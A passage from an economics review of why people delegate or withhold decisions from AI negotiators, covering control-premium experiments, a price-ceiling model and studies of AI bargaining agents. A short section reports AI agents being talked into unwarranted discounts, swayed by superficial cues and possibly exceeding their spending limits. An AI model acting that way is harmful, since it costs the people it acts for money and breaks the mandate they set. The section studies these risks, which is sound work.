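There is less evidence from working businesses. In *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, Buteau summarises a June 2026 working paper by Colaiacovo and Koning on 199 startup founders. The founders' use of AI depended as much on their willingness to delegate work as on their beliefs about what AI could do. A founder may be reluctant to delegate because she values control for its own sake, but also because of her legal liability or the time it takes to check the results. The study therefore supports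 the view that better technology alone will not lead people to delegate, but it does not establish how much of their reluctance is intrinsic.

### A simple rule or a copy of oneself

People also treat different algorithms differently. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, from the Swiss economics institute TWI, describes an experiment in which participants could delegate choices between lotteries to an algorithm. One algorithm always chose the lottery with the highest expected value. The other predicted a participant's choice from her earlier ones, while avoiding clearly bad options.

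Suppose the choice is between a sure €8 and an even chance of €20 or nothing. The first algorithm takes the gamble, which is worth €10 on average. The second takes the €8 if the participant has always preferred the safe option in similar cases. Someone who wants her own preferences followed should like the second algorithm better, since it chooses as she would and saves her the effort of deciding.

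Yet most participants delegated to the first algorithm from the start, and clearly fewer delegated to the second. TWI reports that dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason. Participants mostly stuck with their decision to delegate or not. After a payoff of zero, they were more likely to stop delegating, but only with the algorithm that imitated them.

One possible reason is that people understand a simple rule. A participant who delegates to the first algorithm knows what it will do, so she has in effect chosen a policy for all the lotteries at once. With the second, she has to trust a prediction about herself that she can't check. Another possible reason is that she may hope an algorithm will choose better than she does, and so see no point in one that copies her judgment. The difference between the algorithms is consistent with both explanations, one about control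 and the other about performance.

The high rate of delegation shows that people don't always resist handing over decisions. The London participants, who had also seen how good their advisers were, delegated in only 29 percent of trials. But their advisers often charged more than delegating was worth, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Experience can matter more than it did in the lottery experiment. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes research by Terrucha in which people could delegate their part in cooperation games to an AI. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. A fixed taste for or against AI would not produce this pattern. People could still place a premium on control if earnings outweighed it.

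### Being let down by a person

If people make more use of an AI than of an equally good human, something about the human must put them off. Economists use the term social risk for uncertainty that comes from another person's choice rather than from chance. People often demand better odds to accept a social risk than a risk from chance. A buyer whose broker takes a bribe from the seller has been cheated as well as losing money, unlike someone who loses money in a lottery.

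Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, applied this idea to AI. In three studies, people preferred to delegate to an AI rather than to a human, especially when the decisions involved losses. A machine may seem unable to betray anyone, so a person who fears betrayal by a broker would fear it less from a program. In the third study, explaining how the delegate reached its decisions made people more willing to delegate to a human but not to an AI. This fits the idea that people worry about a human's motives, although it could also mean that they found the explanation of the AI unhelpful.

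Other experiments do not support a special role for losses. In Karlsruhe, participants who had to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy delegated to the AI about as often as those who chose which donation to make (16.2 and 17.7 percent). With a human delegate, the share was 9.0 percent for destroying a voucher and 4.5 percent for making a donation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The London participants, who dealt only with algorithms, also delegated at similar rates for gains and losses.

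Social risk may also explain the result of the main comparison. People may value deciding for themselves equally whether the delegate is a human or an AI, with an added fear of betrayal when it is a human. If so, reluctance to delegate to an AI is a better measure of the wish to decide than reluctance to delegate to a human. It is still an imperfect measure, because an AI agent usually belongs to a company, and a buyer who suspects that the company earns a commission from sellers has reason to fear betrayal too.

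### Handing the choice to a coin

The lottery experiment allows a stricter comparison, because it removes any difference in skill. Freundt and colleagues repeated it in August 2023 with a coin toss in place of the human delegate, so each lottery had an even chance of being picked if participants delegated. Of 246 people recruited on Prolific, 195 remained after the usual exclusions.

| Delegate | Average price in points | Would pay to choose | Average price among them | Would pay not to choose | Average price among them |
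|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 67 | 53.8% | 184 | 27.1% | 119 |
| A coin | 33 | 46.7% | 152 | 31.3% | 123 |

The average price fell by half, from 67 points to 33, or from 5.0 to about 2.4 percent of the expected value of lottery A. About 28 points of the fall came from people who would pay to choose, because there were fewer of them and they would pay less. The other 6 points came from people who would pay not to choose.

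The average amount participants would pay to keep the choice from a coin is still significantly above zero, but the true average could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9 and 56 points. Among the 97 most consistent participants, whose points of indifference are known most accurately, the average was only 15 points and no longer significantly different from zero, so the experiment does not establish that they would pay anything to keep a choice from a coin. The most consistent participants with a human delegate would pay 76 points.

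The samples also differed. Freundt and colleagues collected the data on human delegates more than a year and a half before the data on the coin, and only the earlier samples included Americans. When they repeated the original experiment with students in Fribourg, the price of keeping the choice from a human was 43 points, closer to the 33 points for the coin than to the online average of 67 for a human. The online difference between the coin and the human is statistically significant, but an experiment that randomly assigned people to one or the other would be more convincing.

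Replacing a person with a coin also changes more than who decides, because participants knew the coin's odds but had to guess the person's. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such uncertainty is inherent in losing autonomy. They also consider it unclear whether delegating to a coin means giving up control at all. A participant who tosses a coin may feel that she has deliberately chosen an equal mixture of the two lotteries, or that she has lost the chance to pick the one she wants.

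An AI differs from a coin in several ways. People hire an AI negotiator because they expect it to know more or bargain better than they do, while a coin has no skill. They can see how a coin works, but they usually can't predict what an AI will do. If a program outperforms a participant, she might conclude that she is bad at choosing, but a coin flip gives her no reason to. The price of 33 points is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what people would pay to keep a choice from an AI. Freundt and colleagues note that people might have disliked an automated draw even more than a human delegate.

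### Conflicting interests and no interests

The coin result is hard to reconcile with the project game. People would pay less to keep a choice from a coin, which has no aims of its own, than from another person. This suggests that they dislike being subject to someone else's will. But principals in the project game valued the decision right less when their conflict of interest with the agent was large, whereas they should have valued it more if they mainly disliked being subject to someone else's aims.

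The contradiction disappears if the conflict result comes only from principals who used a simple rule of thumb and required the agent to match their own effort. The project game would then be poor evidence on whether people mind a delegate with different aims.

The experiments in France and Japan raise a second difficulty that this explanation does not resolve. Replacing the student agent with a computer program, with nobody else's earnings at stake, barely changed the value of the decision right in France and roughly doubled it in Japan. Although the program had no will, principals did not give up the right to it more readily than to a student. The Japanese result is also the opposite of what Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found with an AI and a human.

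The stakes may explain why the results differed between the program and the coin. The principal's choices affected her earnings in the project game, whereas participants in the lottery experiment had nothing to gain by choosing. The wish to carry out one's own decision may be strong only when the decision matters, and it would then be about as strong against a program as against a person. When nothing depends on the choice, people may mostly dislike having another person choose for them, and a coin would remove that objection. But participants in the hiring and forecasting experiments faced decisions that mattered and still distinguished between the human and the AI, so the stakes can't be the whole explanation.

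A more direct test would add an AI delegate to the lottery experiment and tell participants that the person, the AI and the coin would each pick either lottery half the time. This would remove differences in skill and in known odds. If people would pay more to keep the choice from the AI than from the coin, they would be objecting to something about AI other than that it is a machine without a will. If they would pay the same amount in both cases and more to keep it from the person, the coin would be a better stand-in for an AI than it now appears.

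## How the wish for control narrows an AI negotiator's mandate

A buyer who likes to decide for herself will hand a negotiation to an agent only if the agent earns her enough extra to make up for the control she loses. The premiums measured in experiments give a rough idea of how much is enough. Adding a premium to the van example shows whether she would send the agent and what price limit she would set. These calculations are illustrations that combine laboratory results with a simple model, and none of them comes from observing people instruct AI negotiators.

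### How much better the agent must be

Suppose a person would earn 100 by deciding alone. For each experiment, the table shows how much an agent would have to earn for someone with the average premium to value delegating and deciding alone equally.

| Experiment | Who or what decides otherwise | Average premium | Agent must earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundt and colleagues, coin version | A coin | 2.4% | 102 |
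| Freundt and colleagues, main version | Another person | 5.0% | 105 |
| Bartling and colleagues, by expected value | Another person | 7.1% | 107 |
| Owens and colleagues | A quiz partner's answer | 8 to 15% | 109 to 118 |

The last row needs a different formula because Owens and colleagues express the premium as a share s of the earnings a participant could have had. A participant who decides alone therefore earns 1 − s of what she would have earned by delegating. If deciding alone earns 100, delegating must be worth 100/(1 − s), which is about 109 for s = 0.08 and 118 for s = 0.15.

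The London experiment would give a much higher figure of 163, or 144 after correcting for overconfidence. The tiny stakes of each decision may have inflated this figure, so it may not be the best guide to AI even though the experiment's advisers were algorithms.

Averages are also a poor guide to how many people would delegate. In the main version of the lottery experiment, the median price for choosing was less than 1 percent of the lottery's expected value, so an agent that earned 101 percent of that value would have been good enough for about half of the participants. Those who would pay to choose needed an agent that earned about 114 percent on average, while those who would pay not to choose would have accepted 91 percent. The break-even probably varies between countries too. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, by Freundt and Herz, found a widespread preference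 for choosing in nine countries, but stark differences between them.

### Why the figures may not hold in a negotiation

In a negotiation, the 100 could stand for the buyer's gain or for the price, and the experiments can't show which is right. Suppose the van is worth 11,000 euros to the buyer and she could haggle the price down to 10,000 herself. A premium of 5 percent on her 1,000 euro gain is 50 euros, so the agent has to bring the price down to 9,950. If she thinks of the premium as a share of the price, it is 500 euros and the agent has to reach 9,500.

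Haggling also differs from picking a lottery. Some people would pay to avoid it, while others enjoy it. Freundt and colleagues warn that the taste for choosing may depend heavily on context, and that lotteries are only one case. They also say that autonomy, like many goods, may be worth less to people the more of it they have. A buyer might then hand over one purchase willingly but become more reluctant with each further one, and scaling up the price of a single choice would understate what she would want in return for all of them.

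Most participants also knew, or had at least estimated, how good the alternative was. A buyer has to judge for herself how well an AI negotiator would do. Suppose it would earn her 110, but she expects 103 and will delegate only if she expects at least 105. She will turn it down, partly because of the premium she places on control and partly because she underestimates the AI.

The people an AI negotiates with may also treat it differently. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, analysed 2,234 participants who bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could close a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all were people. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less per round. Other players made them lower opening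 offers and left them out of deals somewhat more often, but worse terms accounted for most of the gap. The gap was almost as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human (£0.148 per round) as when they described it as independent (£0.160).

With the same penalty, a buyer's agent labelled as an AI would need enough skill to earn 128 under a human label just to earn 105. The penalty may differ in a purchase from a single seller, who has no third player to turn to. It may also shrink as AI negotiators become common, since it was £0.100 per round against two opponents with the AI label and £0.147 against two with the human label. Until then, a buyer whose agent has to disclose that it is an AI may have a good reason to negotiate herself, even if she doesn't care about control.

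### A cost for each bit of discretion

In the van example, the agent knows θ, the best price for the buyer, on a scale from 0 (5,000 euros) to 1 (15,000 euros), but would like to pay b = 0.1 (1,000 euros) more. A buyer who cares only about the price sets a ceiling of 0.9 (14,000 euros).

Now suppose she also dislikes every bit of discretion she grants. Under a ceiling c, the agent may pay anything from 0 to c, so let this dislike cost her λc, where λ (lambda) is the cost per unit of discretion. Raising the ceiling slightly changes her expected loss from the price at the rate b² − (1 − c)², as it did without a premium, and now also costs her λ. The best ceiling is where these effects cancel out:

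b² − (1 − c)² + λ = 0, which gives c = 1 − √(b² + λ).

| Cost per unit of discretion, λ | Best ceiling | In euros | Loss from the price | Cost of lost control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 14,000 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0.03 | 0.8 | 13,000 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 12,000 | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Above about 0.097 | Does not delegate | – | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |

To find where she stops delegating, write s for √(b² + λ). Her total loss at the best ceiling is then

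s² − 2(s³ + b³)/3.

If she decides alone, her loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The total reaches that level when λ is about 0.097, and above that value she grants nothing. Just before that point, her ceiling is still about 0.67, or 11,700 euros, so she goes straight from a fairly generous limit to doing the deal herself.

She stops so suddenly only because she can set a ceiling but no floor. If she could set both, and the cost depended on the distance between them, the same calculation would put the floor at s and the ceiling at 1 − s. At λ = 0.03, the agent could pay between 7,000 and 13,000 euros. As λ rose, this range would narrow steadily to a single price of 10,000 euros at λ = 0.24.

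Lowering the ceiling from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the buyer's expected loss from the price by only 0.0013. Refusing to send the agent raises it by 0.075, more than fifty times as much. The wish for control may therefore do little harm when it leads people to set tighter limits, but it can be expensive when it keeps them from delegating.

### A cost for delegating at all

The buyer may instead mind that somebody or something else is deciding, however wide or narrow its mandate is. Call this fixed cost F. With the best ceiling, her total loss from delegating is

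b² − 4b³/3 + F.

F is the same at every ceiling, so it doesn't change which ceiling is best. She sets the ceiling at 0.9 whether F is zero or 0.07. She stops delegating once F exceeds 1/12 − (b² − 4b³/3), which is about 0.075.

In the break-even figures of 102 to 118, the premium is a fixed cost of this kind, because participants could not delegate part of a decision. A premium of 5 percent would stop the van buyer from delegating only if the agent would add less than 5 percent to what she expects to gain by dealing alone. She knows so little about the market that the agent would probably add more.

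In Freundt and colleagues' model, the value of choosing can be constant or vary with the stakes. They assume it is constant to keep their estimates simple, and their results do not show whether giving up half a decision feels half as bad as giving up all of it.

A person might also mind delegating only when it takes away her last bit of influence. Lübbecke and Schnedler suggest that a wish for authorship explains why people in studies by Dietvorst and colleagues accepted a superior algorithm once they could slightly affect its result. A buyer like this might feel that setting the ceiling gives her enough of a say. She would then send the agent with a ceiling of 0.9, and her wish for control would not show up in either her decision to delegate or her limit.

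### How to tell the costs apart

If buyers differ in how much they value control, and their loss from delegating is proportional to the discretion they give, their ceilings would range from 0.67 to 0.9 and some buyers would refuse to delegate. If the loss is fixed, some would also refuse, but everyone who delegated would set a ceiling of 0.9. The ceilings set by those who delegate are therefore better evidence of which kind of loss buyers feel than the share who refuse.

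An experimenter could also require everyone to use the agent and let them choose only the ceiling. A buyer who dislikes delegating equally at every ceiling can no longer opt out, so she sets the ceiling at 0.9. A buyer whose dislike grows with the agent's discretion still sets a lower ceiling.

Varying the conflict of interest, b, is another way to tell the two costs apart. When b = 0, the agent wants exactly what the buyer wants and would pay θ every time, so a buyer who has only a fixed cost needs no ceiling. With λ = 0.03, she would still set one at about 0.83. When b rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the best ceiling falls from 0.9 to 0.8 under a fixed cost, but only from 0.8 to about 0.74 when λ is 0.03.

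These tests work only if the buyer believes what the experimenter tells her about the agent's bias, b. A buyer who doesn't mind losing control but thinks b is 0.2 when it is 0.1 will also set a ceiling of 0.8. The experimenter therefore cannot tell from a single low limit whether a buyer values control or distrusts the agent.

### Tastes the agent does not know

People may set tight limits on an AI negotiator for reasons other than distrust or a wish for control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites an audit of 844 work tasks by Shao and colleagues. In nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. The gap could reflect a control premium, but the workers may also have had good reasons that a judgment of technical necessity leaves out.

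One such reason is that an agent can know the market perfectly and still not know what its principal likes. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well an AI model learns people's attitudes to risk. The 267 participants, all US adults, each made 13 choices between two lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar problems. The AI's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions. They then made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would compare these with the AI's.

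| What the AI, Claude Opus 4.5, knew about the participant | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The AI did only 6 percentage points better with written instructions than with no information. It did equally well with just two of a participant's earlier choices, as long as these came from the harder problems. Ellis and Huang conclude that the main difficulty was putting preferences into words. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' own and mentioned expected value much more often.

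The AI matched 74 percent of participants' choices, but a mismatch was not necessarily a bad choice. On the easy problems, where one lottery was clearly better, it matched 99 percent of choices when it had the participant's earlier choices and 95 percent when it had her instructions. Most of the mismatches came from problems in which the better lottery was less obvious, so a wrong pick often mattered less. Some probably reflect participants' inconsistency. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices matched 75 percent, so the AI used those choices about as well as such a model could.

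Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Earlier choices worked better for 46 percent of them and written instructions for 28 percent, and the two methods tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one method for the AI to use, 56 percent of those without a tie picked the better one, which was not significantly more than chance. A buyer who correctly expects an agent to misread her wishes may therefore still choose the wrong way to prevent it.

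In the van example, a buyer with tastes she can't put into words makes the same choices as one with a fixed control premium. Suppose her best price differs from θ by an amount that depends on how much she likes the particular van. She would know this amount on seeing the van but can't write it into the mandate, and it is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever θ is. If its standard deviation is σ (sigma), the agent's ignorance adds σ² to her expected loss at every ceiling. Her best ceiling therefore stays at 0.9, and she stops delegating once σ exceeds about 0.27, or 2,700 euros.

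The buyer might do better with a mandate that sends unusual cases back to her. Contract theorists have long argued that nobody can list every contingency in advance, so it matters who decides when something unforeseen happens. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this argument to AI in organisations. It also warns that a system that proposes options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if a manager still signs off. The buyer's final approval protects her less if the agent has already removed the vans she would have liked.

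### Errors, manipulation and deals that cannot be undone

An agent may also misjudge the market, or the seller may mislead it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports experiments in which AI agents' consumer choices were "easily bent by superficial cues and brittle heuristics". *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a month-long trial in which an AI agent running a small shop priced goods below cost and was easily talked into unwarranted discounts. It also cites experiments in which consumers systematically lost money because their agents ran on weaker models. Newer models may resist such tricks better, but the seller may also have a newer model. According to *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), few studies had systematically analysed how consumers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents.

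Even a small risk of manipulation can justify a much lower ceiling. Suppose that with probability q the seller talks the agent into paying the most its mandate allows, and that otherwise the agent behaves as before. The best ceiling then satisfies

(1 − q)[b² − (1 − c)²] + q(2c − 1) = 0.

The second term reflects how fast the buyer's loss grows with the ceiling when the agent pays the maximum. If the agent does this in one deal out of twenty, the best ceiling is about 0.80, the same as for a buyer who cannot be cheated but loses λ = 0.03 per unit of discretion. If the agent does it in one deal out of ten, the best ceiling falls to about 0.75.

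The agent might also exceed its limit. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) observes that research on shopping agents has mostly tested whether they keep to explicit constraints, such as budgets. A buyer who isn't sure her agent will obey has reason to set its limit below the most she is willing to pay.

Uncertainty about the market can also justify a low ceiling. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) studies a principal who knows the average θ but not how likely each value is, and who judges a mandate by its worst case. On the van scale, under the worst distribution, the average θ among the cases where the ceiling binds equals the ceiling itself, for any ceiling between the average price and the top of the scale. Every ceiling in that range, including one far below 0.9, therefore serves her equally well under this distribution. The principal protects herself best by drawing the ceiling at random from a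 suitable distribution and telling the agent the result, so that no single distribution of θ is especially bad for her.

Some strict mandates lose nothing. In an example of Jia's, rescaled to the van purchase, the best price is either 10,000 or 15,000 euros with equal probability. If the buyer permits only those two prices, the agent picks the right one each time. The best simple ceiling would let it pay 11,000 euros when 10,000 was right. An observer might think the buyer chose the two-price mandate because she was obsessed with control, when it was the best rule.

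A principal may also narrow an agent's mandate because the agent could commit her to something she can't undo. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. If an agent's acceptance legally binds the buyer, she may want to approve each deal first. Suppose one deal in fifty is a mistake that she would pay 1,000 euros to reverse. Approval is then worth an average of 20 euros per deal, provided she spots the mistake, and she should insist on it if the time and lost bargains are worth less than that to her.

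A veto is easier to justify on matters the principal understands better than the agent, such as how much a traveller minds a long layover, than on whether the price is fair. Dessein's finding that a veto usually lowers the principal's payoff concerns a principal who knows less than the agent about what she is vetoing, so it does not necessarily count against giving the traveller a veto over layovers.

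### What an experiment must hold fixed

An experimenter can measure how far the wish for control lowers a participant's ceiling only if she knows what ceiling the participant would set without that wish. She could tell participants what the van is worth to them, so that she doesn't have to guess their tastes, and state how likely each θ is, how large the agent's bias is and how often the agent errs. The seller should not learn whether a person or an AI is negotiating. The right to cancel a deal, the time the deal takes and any fees should be the same whether or not the participant delegates.

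The two-part method of Bartling and colleagues could then account for attitudes to risk. A participant first chooses between ceilings of 0.7 and 0.9. Later, she sees the earnings each ceiling would produce, presented as two lotteries with no mention of an agent, and chooses again. If she picks the 0.7 ceiling but prefers the 0.9 lottery, she has given up the lottery she prefers in order to restrict the agent. A choice between 0.8 and 0.9 would be a weaker test, because the difference in expected losses would be only a fifth as large and many participants might hardly notice it.

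Caution alone should not lead her to choose 0.7 in this example. Under a ceiling of 0.9, the agent's price is never more than 0.1 away from the best one, while under 0.7 it can be 0.3 too low and lose her the van. The lower ceiling looks safer because it rules out high prices, so some participants may choose it by mistake. Showing the full range of outcomes beside each ceiling would help distinguish this mistake from a wish for control.

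The starting point matters too. Freundt and colleagues note that their method reveals a preference only among people who have been asked whether to delegate, and that the same people might feel differently if they had never faced the question. An experimenter could give half the participants an agent with full discretion and let them lower its ceiling, while the other half start with an agent that has none and can raise it. If the first group stopped at 0.9 and the second at 0.7, the limits would depend largely on where people began, and whoever chose the default would set much of the mandate.

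## What people do when an AI can negotiate for them

In the experiment closest to the van example, people had an AI negotiator and decided on each turn whether to use it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, analysed the choices of 243 people from Prolific who bargained in groups of three. These choices show how often people let an AI act for them when they could also act themselves, but not how wide a mandate they would have given it, because participants didn't set price limits.

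### Trading chips with an AI's help

Each player started with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but the value of the other colours varied between players, and each player knew only her own values. On her turn, a player offered one trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns, three for each player.

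Two players can both gain from a trade when they value chips differently. If a red chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.80 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both, each gains $0.30 when they swap one for the other. A player's surplus is how much the value of her chips has risen by the end of the game. Zhu and colleagues measured a group's success as its total surplus divided by the largest surplus possible with those chips and values. Participants received $10 plus a bonus equal to their average surplus over three games, which was about $4.50.

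Each game offered one kind of help, and all three kinds ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

- The Advisor recommends an offer, or an answer to someone else's offer. The player can send it, change it or ignore it.
- The Coach comments on a move that the player has already drafted, and she decides whether to revise it.
- The Delegate makes the move itself. The player can read its reasons but cannot change or veto what it does.

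Every group played one game with the Advisor, one with the Coach and one with the Delegate, in random order. A player could always make a move without the AI, so she kept the final say over every move in the Advisor and Coach games. In the Delegate game, she gave it up only on the turns when she used the Delegate. The other players couldn't see whether she had used the AI.

### Stated preferences and actual use

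After the three games, participants said which of the three kinds of help, if any, they would want if they played again, and 21.4 percent wanted none.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose it again | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Used it for at least one offer | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Share of offers made with it | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Share of answers given with it | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
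| Change in group surplus | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |

The last row compares each kind of help with human-only groups, which reached 0.537 of the maximum surplus on average. Only access to the Delegate showed signs of raising the surplus, by 0.084 or about 16 percent. If access had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.033). But testing three kinds of help makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.10, so the evidence for a gain is only suggestive.

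More than twice as many participants preferred the Advisor as preferred the Delegate, yet they used the Delegate almost as often. Most of those who used the Delegate at least once didn't want it for another game. They were apparently willing to hand over single moves, even if they would have preferred a different kind of help overall.

### Where the extra surplus came from

Zhu and colleagues argue that the Delegate did better because participants couldn't edit its offers, whereas with the other tools they acted as a "human filter" that weakened the AI's good ideas. The AI tended to propose trades of 12 or 13 chips, while people acting alone proposed about 10 and preferred cautious, fair-looking swaps, such as one chip for one chip. Participants who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29.4 percent of the time. These changes made the trade smaller in 49.1 percent of cases and larger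 in 37.1 percent. Only 30.5 percent of Coach users changed their offer after getting feedback.

The trades support only part of this account. In the table below, the joint gain is what the two trading partners earned together, and the last column is the total gain from accepted trades divided by the number of offers made, accepted or not.

| Game | How the player made the offer | Offers | Accepted trades | Joint gain per accepted trade | Joint gain per offer |
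|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | With AI | 414 | 158 | $3.20 | $1.22 |
| Advisor | By hand | 315 | 157 | $2.68 | $1.33 |
| Coach | With AI | 326 | 157 | $2.90 | $1.40 |
| Coach | By hand | 403 | 200 | $2.75 | $1.36 |
| Delegate | With AI | 362 | 160 | $3.29 | $1.45 |
| Delegate | By hand | 367 | 186 | $3.11 | $1.58 |

In the Advisor and Delegate games, offers made with AI produced better trades when they succeeded, but they succeeded less often. With failed offers included, offers made with AI were worth slightly less than offers made by hand.

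Users' edits to the AI's suggestions can't fully explain why offers made with AI were worth $0.23 more in Delegate games than in Advisor games. Offers made by hand involved no such edits, and they were worth $0.24 more in Delegate games. Whatever made those games more profitable helped both kinds of offer about equally.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate acted as a market-maker, whose good offers improved trading for everyone. In Delegate games, players who made all their offers by hand each earned 0.218 of the maximum group surplus, about 22 percent more than the average player in a human-only group (0.179). That difference is not quite statistically significant, even before correction (p = 0.054). But the Advisor games had almost the same number of successful AI offers, with nearly the same value, and players who made all their offers by hand in those games gained nothing.

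Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that good bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was the Delegate. This could explain why the manual players did well, but not why the group as a whole did better. The Delegate may have improved the answers to offers. It answered about a quarter of offers in its games, including some that other players had made by hand, and nobody could overrule it. The difference between the games may also be partly chance.

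### Did participants under-delegate?

A participant under-delegates only if the AI would have earned more for her, which the experiment doesn't establish. In the Delegate games, players who used the AI for at least one offer earned 0.201 on average, while those who never used it earned 0.218. This doesn't show that delegating hurt the users, who may have been weaker players who would have done worse alone, but it also gives no sign that the other players would have earned more by using the AI.

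Zhu and colleagues report a gain of 0.043 for each person who delegated. They divided the average gain from having access, 0.028 per player, by the 64.6 percent who used the Delegate for an offer. This assumes that access benefits only those who use it. If the Delegate had raised everyone's earnings by 0.028, whether or not they used it, the calculation would still give 0.043, even though no one would have gained by choosing to delegate. They accept that their figure combines the benefits of a person's own delegation and of other people's delegation.

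When most of the benefit of delegating to an agent goes to the other players, someone who cares only about her own earnings has little reason to delegate, even if she places no value on control. A group can therefore use an agent too little even if each member uses it as much as is best for her.

### Is the preference for the Advisor a control premium?

Zhu and colleagues interpret the Advisor's popularity as a control premium, because people preferred the option that took more effort but let them decide. But participants gave up nothing by naming the Advisor, so a person who would pay $2 to keep the final say can give the same answer as one who would pay nothing.

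The Advisor was also a sensible choice for someone who didn't value control. Zhu and colleagues avoided telling participants that the AI outperformed people. A player who was unsure about the AI could use the Advisor's good suggestions and reject those that looked bad, but she had to accept whatever the Delegate did. Participants who trusted AI more before the game also used it more, with a correlation of about 0.25.

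In Zhu and colleagues' classification of participants' answers, the most common reason for choosing the Advisor was that it helped people perform well. Some praised it for leaving them in full control, and the paper's discussion emphasises these answers even though they were less common. One participant who preferred the Delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." Those who wanted no AI were mainly concerned about control and trust. They were also the least confident in their ability to play, so overconfidence is unlikely to explain their choice.

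Zhu and colleagues also call algorithm aversion the simplest explanation. The experiment can't separate algorithm aversion from a general wish to decide for oneself, because participants had no option to delegate to a person.

The time limit affects the performance results more than the preferences. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. Advisor and Coach users then had to read its suggestions and act on them in the remaining time, while the Delegate acted directly. The timer may therefore have made the Advisor and Coach look less profitable than they would be without it. It probably didn't make the Advisor more popular, so the preference for the Advisor may have been stronger without the rush.

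Another weakness of the comparison with human-only groups is that those groups took part in an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). The recruitment, pay and interface were the same, but the participants may have differed. The 0.078 difference between the Delegate and Advisor games doesn't depend on the earlier study, since the same people played both games.

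### Was the AI good enough to overcome a control premium?

When the AI played all three seats in simulations, it reached 0.595 of the maximum surplus, compared with 0.537 for human groups. This advantage of about 11 percent is in the middle of the 2 to 18 percent that an agent would need before people would delegate to it, according to the premiums measured in the laboratory. Someone with the average premium from the lottery experiment would delegate to such an agent, but someone at the top of the quiz range would not.

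The AI's advantage is uncertain, however. Zhu and colleagues give a margin of 0.024 for each of the two averages. If these margins are standard errors, as the variation between groups suggests, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere between zero and 23 percent, a wider range than the break-even range. The estimate is also for a group in which everybody uses the AI, not for one player who delegates while the others bargain for themselves.

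The amounts at stake were small too. An 11 percent higher surplus in one game would have added roughly 15 cents to a participant's bonus. Even a slight preference for making their own trades could outweigh that, and most participants didn't know they could earn the extra 15 cents.

An experimenter could measure the premium by telling participants how well each option performs and then adding a bonus for choosing the Delegate. Suppose a participant expects to earn $4.50 with either option but switches from the Advisor to the Delegate only for a bonus of at least $0.30. If the two options take equal effort, keeping the final say is worth $0.30 to her, or about 7 percent of her expected earnings. Repeating the offer with a human delegate would show how much of the premium is specific to AI.

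### What people write in a mandate

In other experiments, people wrote the agent's instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants instruct AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between made both better off. Participants wrote instructions for both roles, tested them as often as they liked and earned a bonus that rose with their agents' share of the $4,000 surplus.

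The experimenters asked for a "strategic playbook" and showed examples of good and bad instructions. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, describes the bad examples as ones that set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price. The good examples explained the negotiating strategy and the overall goals. Because the experiment discouraged tight limits, it can't show how often people set them when left to themselves.

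The advice made sense in this task. A buyer loses nothing by forbidding her agent to pay more than the dealer's price of $22,000. But if she sets the limit at $19,000 and the seller refuses to go below $20,000, there is no deal and the whole $4,000 is lost.

Differences between prompts accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in results, while participants' measured characteristics accounted for about 17 percent. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". A person who lacks it has good reason to negotiate for herself, even if an expert could get excellent results from the same agent.

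In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times over sales, rental contracts and jobs. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many participants assumed a ruthless agent would do best.

A language model scored each prompt for warmth and for dominance, meaning how forcefully the prompt told the agent to pursue its own interests. Agents with dominant prompts got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals and earned more overall. The people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways, so warmth may not explain the whole difference.

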